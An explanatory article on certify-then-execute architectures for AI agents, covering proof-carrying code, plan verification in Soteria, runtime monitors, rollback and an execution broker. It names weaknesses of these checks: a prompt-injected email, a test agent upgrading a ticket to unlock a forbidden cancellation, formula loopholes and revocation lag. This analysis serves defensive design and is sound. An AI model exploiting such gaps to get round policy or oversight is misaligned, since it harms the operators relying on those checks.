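# Certify-then-execute architectures for autonomous systems: verified plans, bounded actions and rollback

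## What it means to certify a plan before executing it

In a certify-then-execute architecture, an autonomous system may act only on a plan that a separate component has already checked. Engineers use versions of it in software agents, robots, spacecraft and cloud infrastructure. A plan here means a set of actions, with their order and branching conditions, that stays fixed once execution starts. The system can use only a limited set of operations, records each step, and has some way to undo a step or stop.

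Much of the recent work concerns language models that call outside tools, such as a booking system, a mail server or a cloud account. The underlying idea comes from operating systems research in the 1990s.

### The parts, and one change to a server

Suppose an operator asks a software agent to raise a web server's limit on simultaneous connections from 100 to 400. The *planner* proposes how to do it. It may be a search algorithm, a person or a language model, and nobody needs to trust it. A reasonable plan would be to save a copy of the current configuration, write the new value, reload the server, send a test request, and restore the saved copy if the test fails.

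The *checker* compares this plan with a *specification*, a precise statement of what executions may or must do. The specification might limit connections to 500 and require a saved copy before any write and a test after every reload. The checker also needs a *contract* for each action, with a precondition (what must hold before the action) and a postcondition (what will hold afterwards if the precondition was met). Finally, it needs an *environment model*, its description of the server and of what actions do there. The model might list the machine's memory as enough for 500 connections.

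If the plan passes, the checker issues a *certificate*, a checkable record of what it approved and under which assumptions. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a design for agents that manage infrastructure, the certificate holds the evidence behind the approval, a validity period, the policy version, a single-use number, and a signature.

The *executor* then carries out the plan using only a *bounded action set*. In the example, it can write this one setting within a fixed range, reload the server and send the test request. It has no command for deleting a disk, so the checker does not have to catch a plan that deletes one. The executor in *Sovereign Execution Broker* also takes the target's live state as an input before it acts, because the target may have changed since the approval, which is called *drift*.

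An *audit record* stores what the planner proposed, what the checker approved, what the executor did and what happened as a result. Approval and outcome should be separate entries. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference architecture for multi-agent systems, requires this separation. The component that authorizes work must not report that the work took place or succeeded, and only evidence from execution can establish that.

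*Rollback* is any procedure meant to return a system to an acceptable earlier state. NETCONF, a protocol for configuring network devices, has had a form of it for years. Under the rule reproduced in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, a device that receives a "confirmed commit" must revert the change unless a second, confirming commit arrives within a set time, 600 seconds by default. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* documents the mechanism in a commercial product, with an adjustable deadline. The revert needs no further instruction, so it can happen even if the change has cut the operator off from the device.

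Web servers often have a simpler safeguard. When nginx reloads, according to its *Beginner's Guide*, it checks the syntax of the new configuration file, tries to apply it, and returns to the old configuration if that fails. The syntax check alone would not catch a limit of 4,000 typed in place of 400, because both are valid. Returning to the old configuration also doesn't recover the requests that a badly configured server turned away in the meantime.

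### Finding is hard, checking can be easy

Separating the planner from the checker lets people put their trust in the checker, which has the simpler job. Necula and Lee (1996) developed this idea for programs in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* and called it *proof-carrying code*.

Necula and Lee worked on packet filters, small routines that an application gives to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to select the network packets it needs. A filter runs inside the kernel for speed, but a stray write there can corrupt the whole machine. Older solutions ran the filter through a slow interpreter, inserted extra checks into it, or relied on a trusted compiler. Necula and Lee instead required the filter's supplier to provide a formal proof that it was safe.

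The kernel first publishes a safety policy. For packet filters it permits reads only from the packet and a small scratch memory, permits writes only to the scratch memory, allows only forward jumps, and protects certain registers. A mechanical procedure then turns any filter into a logical formula. It works backwards from the last instruction, adding for every read the condition that the address is readable and for every write the condition that it is writable. With *VC₀* for the condition that accumulates at the first instruction and *Pre* for what the kernel promises when it calls the filter, the formula to prove is:

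*for all register values and memory states, Pre ⇒ VC₀*

The supplier finds a proof and attaches it to the code. The kernel recomputes the formula from the code it receives and checks that the attached proof proves that formula. If someone has altered the code, the formula will most likely have changed and the old proof will not prove it. If the proof is still valid for the recomputed formula, the altered code is also safe.

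Necula and Lee wrote four filters of 8 to 47 machine instructions. Their theorem prover, which they called a toy, took about 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no human help. Checking a proof was thousands of times faster, at 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds. The proof checker was about five pages of C, short enough for a suspicious programmer to write their own. The filters then ran without further checks, about ten times faster than standard interpreted filters.

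Two limits of the result also apply to plans. First, finding a proof is undecidable in general, so no procedure succeeds in every case, and for a routine with a loop the researchers had to supply a key fact about the loop by hand. Second, the policy placed no condition on the final state, so a filter that was safe but selected entirely the wrong packets would have passed.

Linux developers are now returning to the same split between finding a safety argument and checking it. The Linux kernel accepts small extension programs in a format called eBPF, and a verifier inside the kernel currently does both jobs. Fink (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, points out that this verifier has become hard to audit and that its bugs can let malicious programs through. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposes leaving the hard reasoning to solvers outside the kernel, which have more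 than 500,000 lines of code and which nobody has to trust, and checking their proofs with about 5,000 lines inside it. Of 512 programs that the verifier had rejected, 403 could pass this way.

Program verification extends readily to plans. *Proof-Carrying Plans* (Hill and Komendantskaya, 2020) treats a plan as a function and its preconditions and postconditions as types, so that a proof assistant can check it. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes its plan in a small formal language, and an automatic program verifier checks the plan before any tool runs. If the plan is rejected, the model gets it back with a diagnosis and can retry a limited number of times.

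Unlike proof-carrying code, *Soteria* requires people to trust a general-purpose theorem prover, because the model delivers a plan without a proof and the verifier has to find one itself. He and colleagues acknowledge that the prover may not finish. In *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), which describes the approval side of the broker design, the certificate is a signature attesting that an approval gate ran the checks its policy requires. The signature is only as reliable as those checks. Necula and Lee had objected that a signature on code establishes only where the code came from, and that anyone can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one.

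### Before, during and after

A system can protect itself at three moments, one of which is before execution, when the whole plan is approved. Approval at this stage is especially useful for enforcing obligations that must be met later in the plan. For example, one rule in the tests of He and colleagues required an agent to read a file back after writing it. No guard can determine at the time of the write whether the read will follow, but a checker that has the whole plan can require the read on every successful path.

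The checker lacks the actual values, which become available only when an action is about to run. A *runtime monitor*, which compares each action or observation with the specification during execution, has them. Meijer's 2025 article *Guardians of the Agents*, which argues for proofs before execution, gives an example from programming. Java and .NET verify code before it runs but still check every array index at run time, because the earlier verification does not cover index ranges. However, a monitor can halt a sequence after some of its actions have already run. In another of Meijer's examples, a malicious email instructs an agent to forward a summary of the mailbox to an outsider. By the time a monitor blocks the forwarding, the agent has already fetched and processed the private mail.

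A verified plan can still need rollback. Meijer claims that verification beforehand eliminates this need because only verified workflows execute, but that can hold only for violations the specification describes, and only if the world behaves as the model predicts. A server that runs out of memory during a configuration reload needs its old configuration back, whatever the checker proved. Meijer and colleagues in effect concede this, since their system aborts when a tool's result breaks the tool's contract, on the ground that the proof about the plan can no longer be trusted. Earlier steps may already have taken effect by then.

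Repairs can also introduce unchecked actions. *ADF-EA* (2026), a design for agents that operate devices, therefore validates repairs as revisions of the plan, and it does not count a proposed repair as evidence of what the earlier action did.

Real systems combine these protections in different ways. *Soteria* puts a monitor in front of every tool call, even when the plan has passed verification. If the planner runs out of retries, the system executes the best partly verified plan and relies on the monitor for the remaining checks. Under a strict reading of certify-then-execute, it would have to stop.

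### What every guarantee assumes

All the guarantees in this field depend on the same three conditions. The property holds if the environment model is right, the specification captures what people meant, and the executor does only what the checker approved.

Let *Runs(M, π)* be all the executions that plan *π* can have according to the environment model *M*. The checker proves that every one of them satisfies the specification *S*. The operator cares about the execution that actually takes place, *r*. The checker's proof covers *r* only if *r* is in *Runs(M, π)*, which requires both an accurate model and an executor that follows the plan. Satisfying *S* makes *r* acceptable only if *S* excludes everything the operator would object to. The checker must also be sound, which is why it is kept small.

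The packet filter's proof already depended on a model, which assumed that the kernel would pass the filter packets of at least 64 bytes. Given a shorter packet, a certified filter could read past the end, even though its proof was still valid. He and colleagues state the corresponding assumption for agents, which is that the contracts must accurately describe what the tools do.

Errors in a specification are harder to notice. Meijer imagines a user who asks an agent to delete two files, foo.txt and bar.txt. The natural postcondition is that neither file exists afterwards, but a plan that deletes every file ending in .txt also satisfies it. The remedy is a *frame condition*, a clause that requires everything outside the request to stay unchanged. This clause is easy to put in the wrong place. Meijer's listing attaches it to the delete tool, where it protects only files that do not match the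 deletion pattern. To rule out a plan that deletes every .txt file, the task's own specification must include the frame condition.

*Tether* (2026), a policy engine for monitoring agents, addresses the same difficulty by proving that a written policy maintains stated invariants over action sequences of any length. The proof catches errors in the policy if someone has stated the right invariants.

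Ordinary security work can help most with the condition on the executor. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* sketches a proof that an agent cannot change infrastructure without a valid certificate, and lists its assumptions: the infrastructure accepts changes only from the broker, the broker verifies signatures, the signing key stays secret, and the active policy determines which checks apply. If the agent can use a forgotten administrator password, the first assumption is false, and the argument, though still correct, no longer applies to that installation.

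Deterministic execution is separate from certification, though people often present it as the same kind of guarantee. A deterministic component always gives the same output for the same input. *Faramesh* (2026), a control layer between an agent's reasoning and its actions, makes authorization deterministic, so the same action, policy and system state always yield the same decision. An auditor can then replay an old decision, or rerun it with one input changed, which helps find faults. But if someone has typed the connection limit as 5,000 instead of 500, a deterministic checker will approve the same excessive change every time. A sound check of the plan that eventually runs is also just as strong if a language model proposes a different plan on every attempt.

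### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof covers every execution the model allows, including ones nobody thought to test, but it doesn't show whether the model matches the real system.

Controlled experiments run the actual software, so they can expose a wrong contract or a monitor that blocks too much. They can also show what each component contributes by removing one at a time. However, they cover only the cases tried. He and colleagues tested 207 tasks, so a clean result is evidence about those tasks and, less certainly, about similar ones. Mistakes in the specification also carry over into the scoring. While auditing their results, the researchers had to correct some rules and add missing ones.

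Records from deployed systems reflect the drift, unusual hardware and hurried operators that laboratory tests leave out. They can show that a design works for years at a given scale, but rarely why, because there is seldom a comparable system without the checker, and operators choose what to log and publish.

Accident investigations work backwards from a single failure, often in more detail than any experiment, and can identify which assumption was false and who had relied on it. They do not give a failure rate because they exclude changes that went as planned.

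## What a proof about a plan establishes

He and colleagues describe how *Soteria* verifies a plan in enough detail to follow by hand, with an airline's customer-service agent as their example.

### The plan as a graph

A customer asks the agent to cancel reservation RES123. Two of the airline's rules matter in the example. The agent may cancel only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, and it must first verify that nobody has flown any of the flights yet. (The airline's complete policy allows cancellation on other grounds too.)

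*Soteria* requires the planner to write its plan as a *guarded transition system*, a directed graph whose nodes, called states, are the stages of the procedure. The edges, called transitions, lead from one state to another, and each performs at most one action, such as a tool call. A transition can have a *guard*, a yes-or-no condition on the data collected so far, and the executor may take the transition only if its guard is true. An end state is either accepting, which means the task is complete, or halting, which means the plan cannot safely continue. The graph may not contain cycles, so the checker can work through the states in order and is sure to finish.

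For RES123, the planner proposes the plan below. The right-hand column lists what the checker knows when an execution arrives at each state.

| State | What happens there | What the checker knows on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| `LOOKUP` | `Get-Resv(rid)` stores the reservation in `resv` | `rid` is a valid reservation ID |
| `CHECK_AGE` | `Hours-Diff` stores the hours since booking in `hrs` | the same, and `resv` satisfies the postcondition of `Get-Resv` |
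| `CHECK_RULES` | go to `DO_CANCEL` if `hrs` ≤ 24, otherwise to `NOT_PERMITTED` | the same, and `hrs` satisfies the postcondition of `Hours-Diff` |
| `DO_CANCEL` | `Cancel-Resv(rid, reason)` cancels the reservation | the same, and `hrs` ≤ 24 |
| `DONE` | accepting end state | the same, and the postcondition of `Cancel-Resv` |
| `NOT_PERMITTED` | halting end state | as at `CHECK_RULES`, and `hrs` > 24 |

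The cancellation plan has no step that checks whether anyone has flown, and the airline's software would not catch the omission. The example comes from *τ²-Bench* (2025), a set of simulated customer-service tasks whose policy document includes a warning to agents that the cancellation tool does not check the rules.

### Three conditions on the plan

The right-hand column of the table shows the *symbolic state*, written *Σ(s)* for state *s*, which is a logical formula describing every combination of values the plan's variables could have at that point. The checker has no fixed value for the booking's age, which could be 3 hours or 300, so it checks all the possible ages at once.

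The formula grows along each transition. Suppose a transition leads from *s* to *s′* under guard *g* and calls tool *a* with arguments *v*, and the tool returns *r*. The checker takes what it knew at *s*, adds the guard, and adds the tool's postcondition *Qₐ*:

*Σ(s′) = Σ(s) ∧ g ∧ Qₐ(v, r)*

Here ∧ means "and". If several transitions lead into the same state, the checker joins their formulas with "or", because an execution may have reached it through any of them.

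With these formulas the checker tests three things. Every tool call must meet the tool's precondition *Pₐ*:

*Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ Pₐ(v)*

The facts the checker has established for that state, together with the guard, must imply the precondition. For example, if `Cancel-Resv` requires a valid reservation ID, the call in `DO_CANCEL` passes because the plan started with a valid ID and never changed it.

The plan must also never get stuck. In every state that has outgoing guards *g₁* to *gₙ*, at least one guard has to be true:

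*Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ*

The two guards in `CHECK_RULES` cover every possible age of a booking. If the planner had written `hrs` < 24 and `hrs` > 24, a booking exactly 24 hours old would satisfy neither guard, and the checker would reject the plan. The same test also requires *Σ(s)* to be satisfiable in every state before the end, because a state that no execution can reach usually means the planner has made a mistake.

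Finally, every path to an end state must satisfy every policy rule:

*for every path p to an end state and every rule φ, calls(p) ⊨ φ*

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", and *calls(p)* is the sequence of tool calls along the path with their arguments and results. The rule about flown flights looks like this as a formula:

*for every call c to Cancel-Resv, there is a call c′ to No-Flown with c′ ≺ c, c′.rid = c.rid and c′.result = true*

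The symbol ≺ means "happens before". Every cancellation therefore needs an earlier check of the same reservation, and that check must have confirmed that nobody has flown.

### Why the plan fails, and what repairs it

The plan's variables hold only current values, but the rule about flown flights concerns past calls. The checker therefore keeps a *ghost state*, extra bookkeeping that exists only during verification. It contains a step counter, a log of the calls to each tool named in a rule, and a record of which tool outputs went into each variable. At every end state, *Soteria* turns each rule into a statement about these logs and passes it to Dafny, its program verifier.

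On the path to `DONE`, the log for `Cancel-Resv` has one entry and the log for `No-Flown` has none. The formula requires an earlier `No-Flown` call, so Dafny reports an error. The path to `NOT_PERMITTED` satisfies the rule trivially because it contains no cancellation, but one violating path is enough for *Soteria* to reject the plan.

To repair the plan, the planner adds a state `CHECK_FLOWN` after `LOOKUP`. The new state calls `No-Flown(rid)` and stores the result in a variable `ok`. Because `No-Flown` can return false and the formula requires a true result, the plan must also branch on `ok` and cancel only if it is true. With that guard, the symbolic state at `DO_CANCEL` includes `ok` = true. In the logs, `No-Flown` appears at step 1 and `Cancel-Resv` at step 3 (counting from zero), both with the same reservation ID, and the proof succeeds. The sample execution that He and colleagues print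 for the repaired plan follows a customer who has not flown, but the proof must also cover a customer who has.

Like the safety policy for packet filters, the three conditions do not require the plan to do what the customer asked. A plan that looked up the reservation and then refused every request would satisfy the rule about flown flights, since it would never cancel anything. He and colleagues treat task completion separately, as a condition on the final state of the airline's database, and measure it in their experiments. A plan can also have its own postcondition. In the example, the reservation must end up canceled or, if the policy did not permit the request, unchanged. Such a postcondition brings the proof closer to showing that the plan completes the task, provided that whoever writes it states precisely when a refusal is justified.

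The encoding loses some precision in rules about where a value came from. One sample rule requires the agent to derive a refund from the reservation being refunded. The checker enforces this by requiring the refund amount to have the lookup tool's tag in the record of origins. The tag identifies the tool but not the individual call, so as far as the published encoding goes, a plan that looked up two reservations could refund one of them at the price of the other. The checker would confirm only that the plan looked up the right reservation and that the amount came from some lookup. The rule also does not specify how to calculate the refund, so twice the fare would still count as derived from the reservation.

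### Procedures verified once

Much of an airline's policy consists of standard procedures, such as canceling, refunding and rebooking. *Soteria* keeps a library of *sub-plans*, one for each procedure, and verifies each in advance against a contract. For the request "cancel my reservation and refund me", the planner writes only a short parent plan, which invokes the cancellation sub-plan and then the refund sub-plan. The parent plan also needs a branch in case a sub-plan halts.

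The checker treats a sub-plan like a tool. It proves that the parent plan meets the sub-plan's precondition, assumes the postcondition from then on, and never examines the steps inside. This keeps the proof about the parent plan small, however long the sub-plan is.

Checking procedures separately can miss violations of a rule that spans several of them. *No Certificate, No Execution* (Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi, 2026) proves that every action in a sequence can be permissible while the sequence as a whole is not. Its example is a policy that allows at most five queries to a protected database within a certain time. Each of six queries may be authorized, but together they exceed the limit. Similarly, if two sub-plans make three queries each, both comply with the limit, but a parent plan that invokes both breaks it. A checker that sees only the sub-plans' contracts can detect this only if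 the contracts report how many queries each sub-plan makes.

### Model checking and plan validators

*Model checking* compares every state that a system can reach with requirements in a formal logic. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) applies it to everyday plans that a language model writes. Its rules are in linear temporal logic, which can express that something must always hold, must eventually happen, or must happen before something else.

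In one scenario, a family counselor has to take three relatives, A, B and C, from a waiting room to a counseling room, one at a time. Because of family conflicts, the counselor must not leave A alone with B, or B alone with C. One rule is "always, if B and C are in the same room, the counselor is there too". A plan that starts by taking A breaks this rule because it leaves B and C alone in the waiting room. A correct plan takes B first, then fetches A, brings B back to the waiting room, takes C across, and finally returns for B. The model checker reports which rule a plan has broken, and the language model uses the report to try again.

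According to He and colleagues, *VeriPlan* handles only flat lists of steps, without branches or conditions. That is enough for the counselor, who can settle the order of the trips in advance. The airline agent cannot choose the right action until it knows when the customer booked and whether anyone has flown. A proof about its plan must cover every answer the tools could return, so the plan needs branches.

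Classical planning, an older branch of artificial intelligence, has a simpler test. Its standard notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A state *s* is a set of facts, and an action *a* has preconditions *pre(a)*, facts that it adds, *add(a)*, and facts that it deletes, *del(a)*. A validator replays the plan *a₁, …, aₙ* from the initial facts *s₀*. At every step *i* it checks that the preconditions hold and computes the next state, and after the last step it checks that the goals *G* hold:

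*pre(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ₋₁,  sᵢ = (sᵢ₋₁ \ del(aᵢ)) ∪ add(aᵢ),  G ⊆ sₙ*

Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, use this test on plans for tool-using agents, including plans written by language models. One test domain is a phone that needs cellular service to send a message, and the user must turn off low-battery mode before turning on cellular service. A plan that follows this order passes, but one that starts by sending the message fails at that step.

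The replay needs no theorem prover, and unlike *Soteria*'s three conditions, it includes the goal. But it works only if the facts and the effects of actions are known beforehand, and an agent often calls a tool because it doesn't know the answer. Shrestha and colleagues get around this by recording only whether a value is available, not what it is. Suppose a user wants the weather in Paris and Nice on Monday and in Nice on Tuesday. The request takes seven calls, but the planner returns a valid plan with five, because one city lookup makes "a latitude" available for both cities. The language model has to detect during execution that Nice needs its own lookup. The validated plan fixes which kinds of calls the agent needs and their order, but it does not establish that the agent will use the right coordinates.

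### Rejected plans and impossible tasks

A checker that approves only permissible plans is *sound*. A checker that approves every permissible plan is *complete*. Liu Yanglet and colleagues require soundness and explicitly give up completeness. In their notation, the certified sequences are a subset of the permissible ones:

*L_cert ⊆ L_Π*

A rejection can therefore mean that the plan breaks a rule, or that the checker couldn't decide. The second case comes up in practice because the solvers behind Dafny handle only limited parts of logic, and He and colleagues give verification ten seconds per state. The plan may well satisfy a rule that is still unproved when time runs out. The safe response is to treat that rule as failed, and *Soteria* has a strict mode that runs only fully verified plans. This mode also rejects some correct plans.

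Rejections are also weak evidence that a task is impossible. In most of their tests, He and colleagues let the planner retry eight times. Even if every attempt fails, there may be a correct plan that the language model did not produce. Of the planners that Shrestha and colleagues compare, only exhaustive search can prove that no plan exists.

The search used by Shrestha and colleagues starts from the initial facts and tries every applicable action. It does the same from each new state, level by level, and discards any state it has seen before. If it reaches a state in which all the goals hold, it returns a valid plan with the fewest possible actions. If it has expanded every reachable state without meeting the goals, it returns NOPLAN. If it runs out of its budget, which they set at 2,048 states, it returns LIMIT.

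NOPLAN is a certificate that no valid plan exists in the planning model. The search has tried every action from every reachable state, so it would have found a valid plan if there were one. Shrestha and colleagues also prove that any successful execution under their system's rules corresponds to a valid plan in the model. After NOPLAN, therefore, no sequence of calls that passes those rules can complete the request, whatever the language model proposes.

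A LIMIT result means that the search used up its budget, which proves nothing about whether a plan exists. The number of states can double with every additional fact, so twelve independent requests that need only one call each produce 4,096 combinations of finished and unfinished requests. The search would reach its limit before it found the obvious twelve-step plan.

The certificate also applies only to the tool catalog as the system has translated it into PDDL. If one tool returns a field called `lat` and another requires `latitude`, the search treats the fields as unrelated unless someone has declared them to be the same. It can then correctly return NOPLAN for a request that a person could complete with the same two tools. When an operator sees NOPLAN, a missing connection between tools is therefore one of the first things to check for. It is not yet clear how often the certificate helps.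 In the tests, 11 percent of turns ended in either NOPLAN or LIMIT, and Shrestha and colleagues did not measure how many were NOPLAN.

### Contracts cover what tools report

The proof about RES123 relies on the contracts of four tools. In *Soteria*, a postcondition relates a tool's inputs to its outputs, so the proof covers what the tools return but doesn't establish that it matches the airline's actual records. Suppose `No-Flown` reads a table that the airline updates overnight. It returns true for a customer who flew this morning, and the agent cancels a partly used ticket. This violates the policy even though the plan was verified and the executor followed it exactly.

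Aborting when a result breaks the tool's contract, as He and colleagues do, is a partial solution. For example, execution stops if `Cancel-Resv` returns a reservation whose status is not "canceled". But this check happens only after the call has run, and it cannot catch a wrong result that the contract allows. If the contract for `No-Flown` requires only a true or false result, a wrong one still passes.

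Plans can also delegate a judgment to a language model, and the proof then depends on the model's answer in a similar way. In one example, the model is asked to select flights with enough seats in the requested cabin. The plan includes a condition that the model must select at least one flight and that each selected flight must have enough seats. The proof assumes the selection meets this condition, and *Soteria* checks it when the answer arrives. If the model still fails the condition after a fixed number of retries, execution halts. Neither the proof nor the check covers a requirement missing from the condition, such as a customer's wish to arrive before noon.

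### From a written policy to formulas

The checker compares a plan with formulas that somebody has to translate from an airline's written policies. The proof cannot reveal a mistake in that translation.

He and colleagues use a language model to draft the formulas, then review them by hand. They go through the policy clause by clause and check that at least one formula corresponds to each rule that governs a change to the database and that tool calls can reveal. Turning the airline policy into 24 formulas took a few hours.

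Unreviewed translations can have the wrong meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, calls specification the field's bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations into PDDL had the right meaning, though such translations are usually well formed. A checker does not detect that a well-formed formula has the wrong meaning, so the resulting proof gives false assurance. The figure is from that benchmark alone and does not measure what a human reviewer would have corrected. The review rates the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of its nine main claims.

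Human review can miss errors too, and the airline formulas contain what look like two examples. One concerns cancellation. The policy in *τ²-Bench* allows a customer to cancel if they booked within the last 24 hours, the airline canceled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or they have travel insurance that covers their reason for canceling. The formula that He and colleagues list reduces the last condition to having insurance. An insured customer who has changed their mind would qualify under the formula but might not under the policy. One of the paper's sample plans does restrict insured cancellations to reasons of health or weather, but if a planner left that restriction out, the checker would have no formula for detecting the omission.

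The other example is a compensation rule, which He and colleagues summarize as $100 per passenger for a canceled flight and $50 for a delayed one. Their formula allows either amount, and a separate formula requires that the flight was canceled or delayed. Neither formula connects the amount to the type of disruption, so a plan that paid $100 per passenger for a delay would satisfy both.

The clause-by-clause check might miss either problem, because each clause has a corresponding formula, even though the formula is weaker than the clause. A reviewer can find such gaps by writing down executions that the policy clearly forbids, such as an insured customer canceling on a whim, and checking whether the formulas reject them.

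Lee and colleagues' *VeriPlan* instead translates the user's words into formal rules, then translates the rules back into ordinary language for the user to confirm. A user who reads "the customer has insurance" might notice that the reason is missing. But the user sees only a paraphrase, and an inaccurate one could hide an error in the rule.

### Policies with more than one reading

Even a perfect translator would have trouble with a policy that doesn't answer the question. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) found 15 places where the same airline policy was silent, ambiguous or contradictory. Seven of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks depended on at least one of them.

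One gap in the policy concerns basic economy tickets. The policy forbids flight changes on these tickets but allows them on others, and it lets basic economy customers upgrade to a better cabin. It doesn't specify whether a customer may upgrade first and then change flights. Some of the agents Cao studied did this and others refused, and Cao considers both defensible.

A formula must settle whether an agent may upgrade a basic economy ticket and then change its flights. The formula that He and colleagues list for flight changes requires an earlier lookup that showed a cabin other than basic economy, unless the call itself changes the cabin. An agent can therefore upgrade the ticket, look up the reservation again and change the flights, and the formula permits every step. The translation encodes the lenient reading, whether or not anyone intended it.

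The cancellation formula has the same structure, and there the lenient reading conflicts with He and colleagues' account of the policy. In one test without safeguards, an agent upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then canceled it. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit. But their formula for the grounds of cancellation requires only that some earlier lookup showed business class. An agent that looked up the reservation again after the upgrade, and confirmed that nobody had flown, would satisfy both cancellation formulas.

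Reviewing one clause at a time is a poor way to find this kind of gap, because each clause is clear by itself and the uncertainty arises only when an agent combines them. Cao therefore tests whether each clause covers the situation at hand, settles the edge cases and combines clearly with other clauses, and whether it relies on unstated assumptions. Cao found all the gaps from the text alone, before looking at what any agent had done, so a team could run the same tests before writing its first formula.

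The remedy is to amend the policy, which only its owner can do. In a later version of the benchmark, the maintainers corrected individual tasks without changing the policy. They ended up permitting the workaround in one task that depends on the upgrade question and refusing it in another. A single formula could reproduce both answers only if it also took account of each task's instructions.

Tools can sometimes resolve an ambiguity in a written policy. The benchmark's retail policy had two ambiguities, and neither affected any of its 114 tasks. One was whether a customer could cancel an order after modifying it. The retail software changes an order's status as soon as someone modifies it and then refuses further changes, so the agent's interpretation of the policy makes no difference. Cao suspects that complex policies are harder to build into tools, but a comparison of two domains cannot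 confirm this, because the airline policy was both more complex and less strictly enforced by its tools.

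## How a certified plan is tied to the actions that run

The airline's cancellation tool does not check the rules, so it processes a cancellation whether or not the checker has proved it correct. A separate mechanism has to stop the executor from running an action that is not in the approved plan, running an approved action twice, or running it after the facts behind the approval have changed.

### Limits on the executor

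A bounded action set limits what the executor can do even when the certificate is wrong. In the web-server example, the executor may only write one setting, reload the server and send a test request. These operations need limits on their arguments too, because permission to write the setting would otherwise allow any value, including 4,000.

A limit on each action does not limit the total. An agent that may refund at most $100 at a time can pay out $100,000 in a thousand refunds. A daily ceiling of $2,000 on refunds caps the loss for each day, whatever plan the agent follows and whoever approved it.

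*Faramesh* treats these limits as separate kinds of policy. Lists of operations and limits on scope depend only on the requested action, while rate limits and spending ceilings also depend on what has happened so far, so they need an accurate running total. Suppose $100 of the day's budget remains and two agents each request a $60 refund at the same time. If both requests are checked before either refund is counted, both pass, and the day ends $20 over budget. *Faramesh*'s implementation notes describe updating such totals only after permission, together with the outcome of the action, so this error can occur unless requests are handled one at a time. A safer scheme deducts the $60 at approval and restores it if the refund fails.

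Operators can also limit how many machines a change reaches at once. With a limit of 5 percent per stage on 1,000 servers, a bad change reaches 50 servers before the next check. If that check detects the problem, the other 950 never receive the change. A complete rollout takes 20 stages, and with ten minutes between stages, the last 50 servers get the change 190 minutes after the first 50.

The figure of 50 assumes that the fault shows within one stage. A memory leak that takes 25 minutes to crash a server would pass the checks at 10 and 20 minutes, and by then 150 servers would have the new version. If a fault takes time *D* to become visible and the stages are *T* apart, the exposure is

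*exposed servers = 50 × (1 + ⌊D/T⌋)*

up to all 1,000, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. It also matters which servers go first. Losing 50 of 1,000 web servers costs a little capacity, but if the 50 include every copy of a database, the service stops. Some changes have no stages at all, such as an edit to a single shared record that all 1,000 servers read.

### The Sovereign Execution Broker, step by step

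Limits narrow what an executor can do, but they don't tie it to a particular approval. *Sovereign Execution Broker*, a preprint from June 2026 with a prototype of about 4,200 lines of code, describes that link in detail. Its running example is an agent that wants to open port 443 on a firewall to a range of internal addresses. The approval side has issued a certificate for the change. The agent has no credentials for changing the firewall, so it sends its request to the broker, a separate service that can obtain them. The broker then works through these steps:

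1. It verifies the signature on the certificate and compares the request with it. The certificate number, the single-use number, the operation, the target and the parameters all have to match, so an agent cannot use a certificate for port 443 to open port 22.
2. It checks that the request falls within the certificate's validity window.
3. It checks that the policy version in the certificate is still the current one. Any change of policy therefore invalidates every outstanding certificate, even for actions that the change does not affect.
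4. It checks for revocation. The certificate contains the value that a global counter had at approval. An operator who suspects an incident raises the counter by one, and all outstanding certificates stop working.
5. It queries the live state of the firewall and its surroundings and looks for drift. If someone has decommissioned the subnet since the approval, the request fails here.
6. It stores the single-use number in a database that refuses to store the same number twice, then obtains a temporary credential for this operation on this firewall group. The credential lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of machines, and 900 seconds on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the shortest session AWS allows.
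7. It makes the change. The call passes through a proxy that compares the port and addresses with the certificate, because the permission system at AWS cannot always restrict details like these.
8. It signs a record of the attempt, with its start and end times, its result and, where available, a hash of the resulting state.

If a check fails, the broker makes no change and signs a record identifying the failed check. It also refuses the request if the certificate sets a limit that neither the platform nor the broker's own proxy can enforce.

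For the drift check, the broker keeps only the variables that matter to the contract and measures how far they have moved. With *E* for the evidence at approval, *S* for the live state and *ε* for the tolerance in the contract, the condition is:

*Distance(Project(E), Project(S)) ≤ ε*

The accuracy of this check depends on *Project*, the function that selects the relevant variables. If it leaves out the subnet, the broker will not detect that the subnet is gone, but if it includes too much, harmless edits block the action. With zero tolerance, the prototype rejected 4.2 percent of requests in a simulated workload whose background changes included edits to descriptions and tags.

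Revocation is slower in practice than the fourth step suggests. Each broker keeps a local copy of the counter and refreshes it every five seconds. In tests, up to 5.2 seconds passed between raising the counter and the broker rejecting all requests, so a revoked certificate can still work for about that long. An AWS credential also stays valid for almost 15 minutes after it is no longer needed. Raising the counter does not recall a credential the broker has already issued, so during that time protection depends on the credential's restrictions and the proxy.

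The certificate covers one change rather than a whole plan. Its contract specifies an operation, a target, parameters, constraints and a risk level, but not the change's place in a plan. Suppose a checker has proved that an airline agent looks up the flight records before it cancels. A broker of this design would check the cancellation in isolation, and the certificate would not require the lookup to have succeeded. A designer could fix this by putting the plan's hash and a step number in each certificate and having the broker check for the previous step's outcome record.

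The developers ran 1,000 cases of each of nine faults, such as a reused number or an altered parameter, and the broker rejected every one. This is good evidence that the code performs the listed checks, but the developers chose faults that correspond to those checks, so the result does not show how well the broker would handle an attack they had not thought of. The broker added a median of 28 milliseconds to a Kubernetes change and 137 milliseconds to an AWS firewall change, where the delay hardly matters. Querying the live state took 85 of the 137 milliseconds. The paper's conclusion gives 195 milliseconds for AWS, which does not match its tables.

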